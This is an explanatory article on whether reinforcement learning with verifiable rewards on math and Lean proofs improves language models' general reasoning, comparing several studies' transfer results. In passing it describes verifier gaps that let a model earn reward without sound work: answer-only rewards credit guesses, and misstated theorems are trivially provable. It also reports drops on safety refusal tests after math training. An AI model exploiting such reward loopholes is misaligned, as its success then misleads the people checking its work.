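# Does training AI on mathematics and formal proof improve its general reasoning?

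## What is being trained, and what counts as transfer?

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions, and since about 2024 a good part of it has been practice on problems whose answers a program can check. Mathematics suits this well because a competition problem usually has one right answer. A smaller line of work uses formal proof, in which the model writes a proof in a special language such as Lean and a proof checker accepts or rejects it.

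A model that gets better at algebra might also get better at debugging code, answering chemistry questions or operating software tools, or it might get worse at them. Which of these happens matters particularly for formal proof. If training on proofs makes a model better at tasks in general, then research on theorem provers is also research on general AI capability, even if the researchers intend only to build a narrow tool.

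Most of the direct evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest developers publish little about the mix of data they train on, so it is unclear whether findings from small open models hold for the systems most people use.

### One training step in numbers

This kind of practice is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the post-training of a family of open models. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly relied on a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking function, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or a proof checker.

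Suppose the problem is to find the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, which is 10,000. The model answers eight times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The checker gives a reward of 1 to the two attempts that end in 10,000 and a reward of 0 to the six that don't.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is an algorithm that can use those eight rewards to update the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as an alternative to PPO that uses fewer computing resources. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network about the same size as the model to estimate how well an attempt should do, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward. It subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73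 and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make correct attempts more probable and wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these scores. Every word in an attempt gets the same score, so a mistake in a correct attempt also becomes more probable.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the standard deviation also sets the strength of the update. With $k$ correct attempts out of $G$, the update from one problem is

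$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in which to move the parameters to make a correct attempt more probable, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for a wrong attempt. For groups of eight this works out as follows.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt | Strength of update (σ) |
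|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

A problem contributes nothing to training when every attempt in a group fails or every attempt succeeds, because the group then lacks either a success to reinforce or a failure to move away from. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts will all fail about two times in three. Bay and Yearick calculated from recorded solve rates on 215,608 real math problems that in 44% of groups of eight, the attempts would all fail or all succeed.

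Common recipes also penalize the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, as measured on its answers to the training problems. No term in the objective depends on code or chemistry, so any change in those skills is a side effect.

Given the same problem, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on a written solution, often from a stronger model, by raising the probability of each successive word in it. It does not sample or compare attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran both procedures on the same models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. SFT used 40,000 solutions filtered from the output of a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Reinforcement learning took 200 steps with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, or about 1.6 million attempts, all generated by the model in training.

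SFT can push a model towards solutions it would never have produced, in somebody else's style. RLVR raises or lowers the odds of text the model already produces. If no attempt ever succeeds, RLVR has no correct answer to reinforce.

### One theorem, written two ways

NRICH's school exercise *Adding Odd Numbers* has students add the first 100 odd numbers and later prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Informal math training would use the first task, with the model reasoning in ordinary language and finishing with the answer, 10,000. Formal math training would use the general claim, which looks like this in Lean, a programming language and proof checker.

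```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_first_n_odds (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ k ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * k + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ d hd =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, hd]
    ring
```

Everything up to `:= by` is the statement, and the rest is the proof. `Finset.range n` is the set 0, 1, …, n − 1, so 2k + 1 runs through the first n odd numbers. Lean treats the statement as a goal, and each command in the proof, called a tactic, must prove a goal or replace it with others. `induction` splits the goal into the claim for n = 0 and the claim for n = d + 1, assuming (as `hd`) that it holds for d. `simp` proves the zero case, since a sum of no numbers is 0. In the other case, `rw` splits the last odd number, 2d + 1, off the sum and uses `hd` to replace the rest with d². That leaves d² + (2d + 1) = (d + 1)², which `ring` proves by algebra. Imperial College London's *induction*,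 a page from a Lean course, proves the formula for sums of squares with the same steps.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) explains that once the tactics have run, Lean's kernel checks that the result is a valid proof of the original theorem. The usual reward is 1 if the whole proof passes and 0 if it does not, so a proof whose only error is a misspelled lemma name in the last line gets the same reward as one that is wrong throughout.

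### What each reward lets through

A program that checks final answers has to find the answer first. A common method is to have the model put its answer inside a marked box, and *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) does this for problems with images. A rule-based tool then compares that answer with the correct one; *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives Math-Verify as an example. A model that reaches the correct answer but leaves out the box may score 0.

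The more serious gap is that a model can reach a right answer without a sound argument. The sums of the first one, two and three odd numbers are 1, 4 and 9, so 100² is a good guess for the sum of the first 100. A reward based only on the final answer gives that guess the same full credit as a proof. The University of Toronto's *Proof by Induction* makes the standard point that checking a formula at n = 100 does not establish it for every n.

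Lean does separate them. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, call it a perfect verifier, which is about right for a given statement. But someone has to write the statement, and they can get it wrong. The odd-number theorem was itself misstated in miniF2F, a widely used set of contest problems in formal languages. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) lists the correction. A pair of brackets was missing, so the sum covered only the terms 2k and the 1 was added once at the end. The left side then equals n² − n + 1, which is n² only when n = 1. The misstated theorem has no proof, so every attempt earns 0 and, by the arithmetic above, it adds nothing to training. The opposite error is worse, because a theorem with contradictory assumptions is trivially provable and its proof earns a reward without any mathematics being done.

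Machine translation into Lean introduces subtler errors. *ReForm* (2025), a paper on automatic translation, gives an example in which human checkers found that √11 had become 11 and a degree of at most 80 had become a degree below 80. A proof of the altered theorem would still earn full reward. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof, and the translation prompt in *Mathesis* (2025) requires one after each statement. Lean accepts a file containing `sorry` with a warning, so the training program has to screen out such files.

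A less obvious difference is that a Lean theorem has to assert something, so the formal version of a question with a numerical answer usually states the answer. A problem about exam averages in *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) ends with "Show that it is 76." *MiniF2F* (2021), which introduced the benchmark of that name, pairs a multiple-choice question with a Lean theorem asserting that the expression equals 2. Proving such a theorem means justifying a given number, so it gives no practice at finding the number, which is the informal task.

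The outputs differ in length too. Cheng and colleagues let each informal attempt run up to 16,384 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The limit for the Lean proofs in the paper by He and colleagues was 512 tokens, which was enough for more than 99.5% of them. Some provers do write long informal reasoning alongside the Lean code, but training on bare proofs gives a model very little practice at extended reasoning in words.

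Getting a first success can also be hard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes verifiable rewards as less noisy than human preferences but often rare. How rare they are depends heavily on the checker. If a math problem keeps its five answer options, blind guessing produces at least one success in eight attempts 83% of the time. Blind guessing practically never produces a Lean proof, and a model that writes a valid proof once in a thousand tries has less than a 1% chance of producing one in eight attempts. To deal with this, He et al. drew on 10,000 of the roughly 140,000 machine-translated statements in a collection called Lean Workbook, choosing ones that an earlier, very compute-intensive search had shown to be solvable.

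Unlike an answer key, Lean reports where a proof first fails, so its output can be used to mark individual steps. Kim and Yun used these reports in training to give separate marks to the steps before and after the first error, in addition to the overall verdict. After this training, a prover with 7 billion parameters solved 59.2% of miniF2F's test problems within 64 attempts, a modest improvement from 56.7%. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level theorems, it stayed at about 19%.

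### Transfer and forgetting

In-domain tasks are of the kind a model trained on, and out-of-domain tasks are of other kinds. Transfer is an improvement that training causes on out-of-domain tasks, and forgetting is a decline that it causes on them. To measure either, a researcher has to give the same test, with the same prompts and sampling settings, to the trained model and to the starting model, which is the model before that training.

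Researchers choose where a domain ends. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reinforcement learning used questions related to GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), both in English, and the paper counts all its other benchmarks as out-of-domain. Those benchmarks were also mathematics, made up of problems in Chinese and problems that the model could solve by writing Python. A gain on them is a mild form of transfer. A gain in chemistry or planning would also be called transfer, but it would be a much stronger finding.

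Six tests come up repeatedly in this research:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students, with 15 problems per paper and whole-number answers from 0 to 999.
- MATH500 is a selection of 500 problems from the MATH collection, easier on the whole than AIME.
- LiveCodeBench collects dated problems from programming contests, so that evaluators can pick ones newer than a model's training data. Test cases decide whether a program is correct.
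- GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by specialists.
- ACPBench asks about action, change and planning, for example whether a certain action is possible in a described situation.
- miniF2F has 488 formal statements, half for validation and half for testing. *Visored* (2026), which presents a checker for proofs in near-ordinary mathematical prose, breaks down the validation half: 156 of its 244 problems are algebra and number theory, and 20 come from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

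### How large is a gain?

A score that rises from 10% to 15% has gained five percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. A rise from 80% to 85% is also five points, but only about 6% in relative terms. Relative figures make improvements to weak models look large. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, one of Cheng and colleagues' models went from 3.8% to 9.9% after math training, a gain of about 6 points, or 160%. Points can instead understate improvements to strong models, since going from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of the remaining errors, while going from 10% to 15% removes about one in eighteen. On a single AIME paper, one more correct answer raises the score by nearly seven percentage points.

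Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved in a single attempt, and Pass@N is the share solved at least once in N attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, which a model solves in 40% and 2% of attempts, and training changes those rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 21% to 45%, but Pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50% because the trained model never solves the second problem, which the starting model would almost always solve at least once in 256 attempts.

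He and colleagues saw something close to this with Lean proofs. GRPO clearly improved results with up to 16 attempts, but at the largest budgets, up to 512 attempts, the trained model did worse than the model it started from. They compared the probabilities of individual proofs before and after training and found that GRPO had mostly reinforced correct proofs that were already probable and had almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones. A modified reward that favours rare correct proofs improved the large-budget results but slightly lowered Pass@1. The effect is not universal, since Cheng and colleagues found that Pass@1024 fell on some tests and rose on others.

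The right measure depends on the use. Lean can easily pick out a single valid proof from 64 attempts, so it makes sense to report provers' scores at budgets of 32 or 64 attempts, as Kim and Yun do. A general-purpose model normally gives a user one answer per question. Headline scores for provers and general-purpose models therefore often measure different things.

### The starting model

A raw pretrained model, often called a base model, has only learned to continue text. It may solve a problem and then start another one, or give the right answer outside the box. Suppose such a model reaches the right answer 40% of the time but boxes it in only half of those cases. If only boxed answers count, it scores 20%. Training that taught it only to use the box would double that score. It would also raise the score on every other test with the same answer format, so a gain on a science test would look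 like transfer from mathematics. Some training recipes reward format directly. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) lists a typical reward for math training that gives a point for enclosing the reasoning in the required tags, whether or not the answer is right.

This effect is much smaller when training starts from an instruction-tuned model, which has already learned to follow directions and answer formats. A control run that rewards only format would measure the effect.

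The starting model also matters for reasons other than format. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned one, on the same 48,000 math problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many out-of-domain tests. The models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides instruction tuning, so the comparison does not show why the results differed. Still, a claim about how well training on a set of math problems transfers is incomplete without the name of the starting model.

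Provers present a different difficulty. He et al. started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a specialised prover (a model trained mainly to write formal proofs) that had already had supervised training on Lean. Any effect of that training on its coding or chemistry came before the first measurement. An experiment on whether formal proof training transfers would have to start from a general-purpose model, which will usually write far fewer valid Lean proofs, so more of its groups will contain only failures.

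## What else improves when a model is trained only on math problems?

Three research groups used RLVR to train open models only on math problems, then tested them on other subjects. Coding usually improved somewhat. Science improved for one starting model but not for another, and performance on law, finance and medicine questions mostly did not improve. The groups' conclusions ranged from broad transfer to very little, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measured transfer and which model they started from.

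### One model and 47,000 math problems

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 47,000 math problems, some easy and some hard. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on these problems by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. Training ran for 140 steps, about one and a half passes through the problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. For SFT, they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write solutions to the same problems and kept only those that reached the right answer. They did this twice, once with the larger model in "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and once with that mode off.

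They then gave every model twelve tests. Four test mathematics, including OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. Four need other kinds of reasoning, including HEAD-QA, which uses multiple-choice questions from exams for healthcare specialists. The last four need little reasoning. In CoQA, the model answers a series of questions about a passage. MC-TACO tests common sense about time, such as how long things usually take. IFEval tests whether the model follows explicit instructions, and HaluEval tests whether it can tell facts from fabrications.

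| Test | Starting model | After RL | After SFT (thinking) | After SFT (no thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| GPQA | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
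| HEAD-QA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning improved on all twelve tests. It gained 10.9 points on LiveCodeBench and 15.1 on GPQA, although its training data contained no coding or science problems. Supervised fine-tuning on the solutions with thinking worked nearly as well for AIME and GPQA, but it lowered the LiveCodeBench score by about 8 points and also lowered the scores on all four tests in the last group.

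Some of that loss probably comes from how the model answers rather than from lost knowledge. Huan and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, the finished version of the same model, with thinking on and off. With thinking off, it scored 44.1 on CoQA, 70.7 on HaluEval and 90.5 on IFEval. With thinking on, it scored 2.6, 5.5 and 42.9. Switching modes doesn't change the parameters, so it can't erase knowledge. Long reasoning must therefore greatly lower scores on these tests, as they were scored, and a model that has learned to imitate long solutions will lose points for the same reason. In one example, the researchers asked for a resignation email but told the models to repeat the request word for word first. The SFT model produced more than 3,000 tokens of repetitive text about what the instructions meant without reaching the email, while the RL model repeated the request and wrote the email. But SFT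 on solutions without thinking also led to low scores on CoQA, IFEval and HaluEval, so long reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

Huan and colleagues originally presented this as a difference between reinforcement learning and SFT. In the 2026 conference abstract of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, they instead credit on-policy training, which means training on text that the model itself generated. They report that on-policy training transfers whether the signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning. The SFT they found harmful was off-policy, meaning it used another model's solutions.

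### What the Transferability Index measures

To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each test they take the relative gain over the starting model, and they average these gains within a group of tests. They then divide the average for non-math tests by the average for math tests:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{trained}} - R_b^{\text{start}}}{R_b^{\text{start}}}, \qquad \text{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

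Here $B_g$ is the set of tests in group $g$ and $R_b$ is the score on test $b$. An index of 100 means scores on the other tests improved as much as math scores in relative terms, and a negative index means they fell while math scores rose.

The RL model's relative gains averaged 176% in math (328% on AIME 2024, 309% on AIME 2025, 45% on MATH500 and 21% on OlympiadBench) and 148% on the other reasoning tests (35% on GPQA, 37% on LiveCodeBench, 511% on ACPBench and 7% on HEAD-QA). The second average is about 84% of the first, which gives an index of about 84, but Huan and colleagues report 79.6. A few of their averages also don't match the scores they summarize. For example, they give the RL model's average on the four other reasoning tests as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0.

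ACPBench matters much more than the small discrepancy. It contributes most of the index because the starting model scored only 10.7 on it. Random guessing would score higher on any multiple-choice test with nine or fewer options, so the starting model was probably losing points for the form of its answers. Cheng and colleagues later measured the same starting model at 54.3 on ACPBench. Without ACPBench, the RL model's index falls from 84 to 15.

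The same calculation changes the comparison with SFT. Based on the printed scores, the index on other reasoning for SFT with thinking is about 86 (Huan and colleagues print 68.6), slightly higher than for reinforcement learning. Without ACPBench, the SFT index is about 0. The claim that reinforcement learning transfers better to other reasoning tasks therefore holds only if ACPBench, which makes both indices high, is excluded.

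Another weakness of the index is that it divides by the math gain. SFT without thinking raised AIME 2024 only from 13 to 16 and made LiveCodeBench worse, yet its index on other reasoning is 742 because its average math gain is so small. Percentage points are easier to interpret. Excluding ACPBench, the RL model gained an average of 9.5 points on the other reasoning tests, compared with 26 points in math.

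Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for more than 20 open reasoning models from other developers. All six RL models in their main comparison had a positive index on other reasoning tasks, and five of the six had a positive index on tests that need little reasoning. Eight of the nine SFT models had a positive index on other reasoning tasks, but all nine had a negative index on the tests that need little reasoning. The researchers concluded that the training method predicted transfer more consistently than a model's size or family.

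The audit is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two groups started from different kinds of model. All six RL models started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned ones, which can lose more because their initial scores are higher. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 80.0 on IFEval, against 47.4 for the base version. The index also gives odd results for weak models. The highest index on the low-reasoning tests, 104.5, belongs to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 and its HaluEval score from 1.1 to 2.1, while the other two scores fell slightly. A positive index can hide a loss on an individual test. SimpleRL-14B has an index of 60 on other reasoning, but its GPQA score fell from 49.2 to 39.1.

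### Why code but not law, finance or medicine?

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. From 466 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, they selected 12 small ones trained with reinforcement learning on publicly documented data, then added six related models. They compared each of the 18 with its own starting model on 16 tests of math, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

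They measured change in percentage points, weighted by the number of answers:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_t N_t R_t\,(A_t^{\text{trained}} - A_t^{\text{start}})}{\sum_t N_t R_t}$$

where $N_t$ is the number of problems in test $t$, $R_t$ is how many times the researchers ran it, and $A_t$ is accuracy. A test with 2,000 questions therefore counts ten times as much as one with 200. On average, the 18 models gained 2.87 points in-domain and lost 3.19 points out-of-domain.

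Results varied widely between models. One model trained on code, Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domain. Only five had trained on math alone, so the average loss of 3.19 points doesn't measure the effect of math training. The others had trained on code, finance, chat or a mixture. The out-of-domain scores of the five math-only models rose by 1.7 points on average, mostly because of OREAL-7B, which gained 8.4.

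In the second half of the study, Hu and colleagues started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate the solutions of a much larger reasoning model. They trained one copy on 40,000 math problems, another on 40,000 coding problems and a third on 40,000 knowledge questions. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with the same settings for all three copies and one pass through each set.

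The math-trained model gained 3.13 points on math and lost 1.81 points on code and knowledge combined, both statistically significant changes. It got better at code but worse at knowledge questions. The code-trained model also got worse at knowledge questions. None of the three models improved significantly on its out-of-domain tests taken together.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to how similar the reasoning is between domains. Math and code both have definite steps and exact answers, while a legal or financial question may involve interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence. To test this explanation, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the test questions and GPT-4o label each step of Claude's reasoning with a category such as planning, setting up definitions, calculating or checking. They then compared the mix of steps between domains using the Jeffreys divergence,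 which is 0 for identical mixes and grows as they differ. The divergence was 0.18 between math and code, 0.29 between math and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between code and knowledge questions.

This fits the transfer from math to code, but it doesn't explain everything. The Jeffreys divergence is the same either way, but transfer differed by direction. The knowledge-trained model improved significantly at math, while the math-trained model got worse at knowledge questions. The knowledge-trained model also got worse on the knowledge tests, even though its average reward rose 71% during training.

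A simpler explanation is that many of these questions depend on facts. If a model hasn't learned a drug's side effects, it can't work them out by reasoning more carefully, and solving math problems won't teach them. A model with 1.5 billion parameters also stores fewer facts than a larger one. The study didn't test this explanation directly, and the knowledge tests have their own problems. In the first half of the study, a finance-trained model fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe medical questions. Random guessing would get about a third right, so the scoring was probably missing many answers even before training.

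When Hu and colleagues repeated the math experiment with DAPO, another RLVR algorithm, they got a similar result, with a gain of 3.96 points in math and a loss of 1.27 elsewhere. When they started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, however, the model gained 6.47 points in math and 1.41 elsewhere. They describe their finding as consistent across starting models because the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain gains was about five points each time. But the change from a loss to a significant gain matters more than the gap for judging whether math training helps or harms other skills.

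### The same math problems with two starting models

Cheng and colleagues took the math problems for their Qwen and Gemma runs from Huan and colleagues' collection but used a wider set of tests. OMEGA tests whether mathematical skills extend to new kinds of problem, CodeContests contains programming contest problems, and DELTA requires writing programs that simulate bouncing objects. ToolUse tests the use of software tools, and Science tests scientific knowledge. WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest are safety tests of whether a model refuses when it should.

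| Test | Qwen start | Qwen RL | Qwen SFT | Gemma start | Gemma RL | Gemma SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 25.2 | 48.7 | 17.4 | 21.8 | 23.9 |
| OMEGA | 11.4 | 17.7 | 21.3 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| CodeContests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 11.9 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 6.9 |
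| DELTA | 11.4 | 11.2 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| HEAD-QA | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 38.7 | 34.3 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Science | 42.2 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
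| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 29.4 | 21.0 | 3.9 | 27.3 | 25.6 | 6.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 74.0 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 48.9 |

After reinforcement learning, Qwen improved on eight of the fourteen tests outside mathematics and Gemma on four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight tests. Qwen gained nearly 5 points on GPQA while Gemma lost about 2, and Qwen lost 8 points on ToolUse while Gemma gained 9. Cheng and colleagues attribute such differences to how training changes a model's preferences among solution strategies, only some of which suit other tasks.

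Gemma learned much less mathematics than Qwen. Averaged over the four math tests, Qwen gained 12 points and Gemma about 2, and Gemma's OMEGA score fell slightly. With so little math improvement to transfer, Gemma's flat LiveCodeBench score isn't strong evidence that math and code are unrelated for that model. Its losses on other tests are harder to dismiss, since the training brought little benefit to offset them.

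Both models scored lower on both safety tests, with Qwen losing about 8 points on each and Gemma between 1 and 2. The math reward contains no term for refusing harmful requests, so these losses are a side effect.

SFT hurt performance outside mathematics far more than reinforcement learning did, especially for Gemma, which got worse on all fourteen tests. Cheng and colleagues note that the training solutions came from a larger Qwen model and so suited Qwen better. But both models scored exactly 0.0 on Science and HaluEval, which suggests that the scoring program could not use their answers. The researchers also capped responses on Science at 4,096 tokens, which a model that has learned to write long solutions can easily use up before it answers.

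Cheng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 answers per problem on a few tests. On CodeContests, a coding test, Qwen's Pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 25.8% after math training, but its Pass@1024 rose only from 63.1% to 63.7%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but the range of problems it could solve at all stayed almost the same.

### Why the headlines disagree

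Huan et al. and Cheng et al. both trained Qwen3-14B-Base with the same algorithm on almost the same problems, so their results should agree. These are the changes they found after reinforcement learning, in percentage points.

| Test | Huan and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +42.7 | +18.8 |
| AIME 2025 | +28.7 | +11.2 |
| MATH500 | +27.4 | +11.9 |
| GPQA | +15.1 | +4.9 |
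| LiveCodeBench | +10.9 | +5.9 |
| HEAD-QA | +2.6 | +0.9 |
| ACPBench | +54.7 | +11.8 |
| CoQA | +18.2 | +41.8 |
| MC-TACO | +6.3 | +13.5 |
| IFEval | +0.8 | −6.6 |
| HaluEval | +5.0 | −6.7 |

The reasoning gains are all positive but much smaller in the later study. In both studies, the average gain on GPQA, LiveCodeBench and HEAD-QA was a little under 30% of the average gain on the three math tests. This suggests that the kind of transfer was the same and that the studies differed mainly in how much mathematics their models learned. But the comparison includes only two runs from one starting model, and the ratio clearly doesn't hold for Gemma.

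Huan and colleagues found small gains in instruction following and in recognizing fabrications, while Cheng and colleagues found losses of nearly 7 points. Huan and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning preserves general abilities therefore looks less secure than their claim that its benefits transfer to other kinds of reasoning.

Part of the difference comes from how the two groups measured performance. They scored the same model at 60.4 and 75.5 on MATH500 before training it. They used different evaluation software and prompts, so more of Huan and colleagues' gain may come from the model learning the expected answer format.

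Cheng and colleagues trained for longer, 200 steps against 140, so length of training doesn't explain why the later gains were smaller. Training length may matter in other ways. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain gains widened during training and levelled off after about one pass through the data. When Cheng and colleagues extended their Qwen runs to 350 steps, math scores continued the earlier trend, but coding and planning scores were less predictable.

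The choice of metric matters even more. Applying the Transferability Index to Cheng and colleagues' scores, with OMEGA in place of OlympiadBench, gives about 20 for Qwen and about −34 for Gemma. Huan and colleagues' headline figure for Qwen was 79.6, and most of the difference comes from a single ACPBench starting score. Gemma's four other reasoning scores fell by only 1.7 points on average, but its index is strongly negative because the index divides by the gain in math, which was small. Hu and colleagues' weighted average can instead hide changes, because it pools gains in code with losses in law and medicine. Its sign depends on how many questions of each kind the researchers happened to include.

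Some of the most striking contrasts also rest on very few questions. The ToolUse test probably has 97 questions, because every score Cheng and colleagues report matches a whole number of correct answers out of 97, to within rounding. If so, Qwen lost eight questions and Gemma gained nine, with only one answer sampled per question, and changes of that size could easily arise by chance. GPQA is a little better, with 198 questions and three answers to each. When Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers per question, with slightly different settings, Gemma's loss shrank from 2.2 points to 0.4 and Qwen's gain grew from 4.9 to 9.3. This is good evidence that Qwen's improvement on science questions is real and that Gemma's decline may not be.

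In all three studies, reinforcement learning on math problems raised math scores, and gains on other reasoning tests were smaller on average. Coding usually improved or held steady. LiveCodeBench scores rose by 10.9 points in Huan and colleagues' study, and by 5.9 (Qwen) and 0.3 (Gemma) in Cheng and colleagues' study, while Hu and colleagues' math-trained model improved at code overall. The clearest exception is Gemma's loss of 3.4 points on CodeContests.

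The two experiments also had similar results on medical questions, with HEAD-QA scores changing by +2.6 points in Huan and colleagues' experiment and by +0.9 and −0.5 in Cheng and colleagues'. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that math training doesn't help with knowledge questions. But Cheng and colleagues scored HEAD-QA by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each option, without letting it write out any reasoning first, so their test would have missed an improvement in step-by-step medical reasoning.

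## How does training on math compare with training on code, puzzles or games?

When a model trains only on math and its coding improves, the cause could be the math itself or practice with checkable answers of any kind. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by training models on something else and running the same tests. Several groups have done this with code, and a few with puzzles and games. For raw pretrained models, one kind of practice on code raised math scores almost as much as practice on math did. For hard contest problems and logic puzzles, models mostly needed practice on problems of the same kind.

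### Math first, then code

In NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron* project, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on about 49,000 math problems and then on 8,520 programming problems. They left out proof questions, which have no single final answer to check. They kept the math and programming stages separate because checking 1,024 math answers took about 4 seconds, while checking 1,024 programs against their test cases took more than 9 minutes.

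The starting models had 7 and 14 billion parameters. Like the smaller model Hu and colleagues started from, they had already been trained to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek's much larger model R1. They could already reason at length, so a gain is less likely to come from learning how to lay out an answer. LiveCodeBench v5 contains contest problems from August 2024 to February 2025, and v6 contains problems from February to May 2025.

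| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, start | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| 7B, after math | 65.9 | 52.5 | 44.4 | 37.6 |
| 7B, after math and code | 66.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 44.1 |
| 14B, start | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 47.9 |
| 14B, after math | 76.6 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 50.9 |
| 14B, after math and code | 75.7 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 54.9 |

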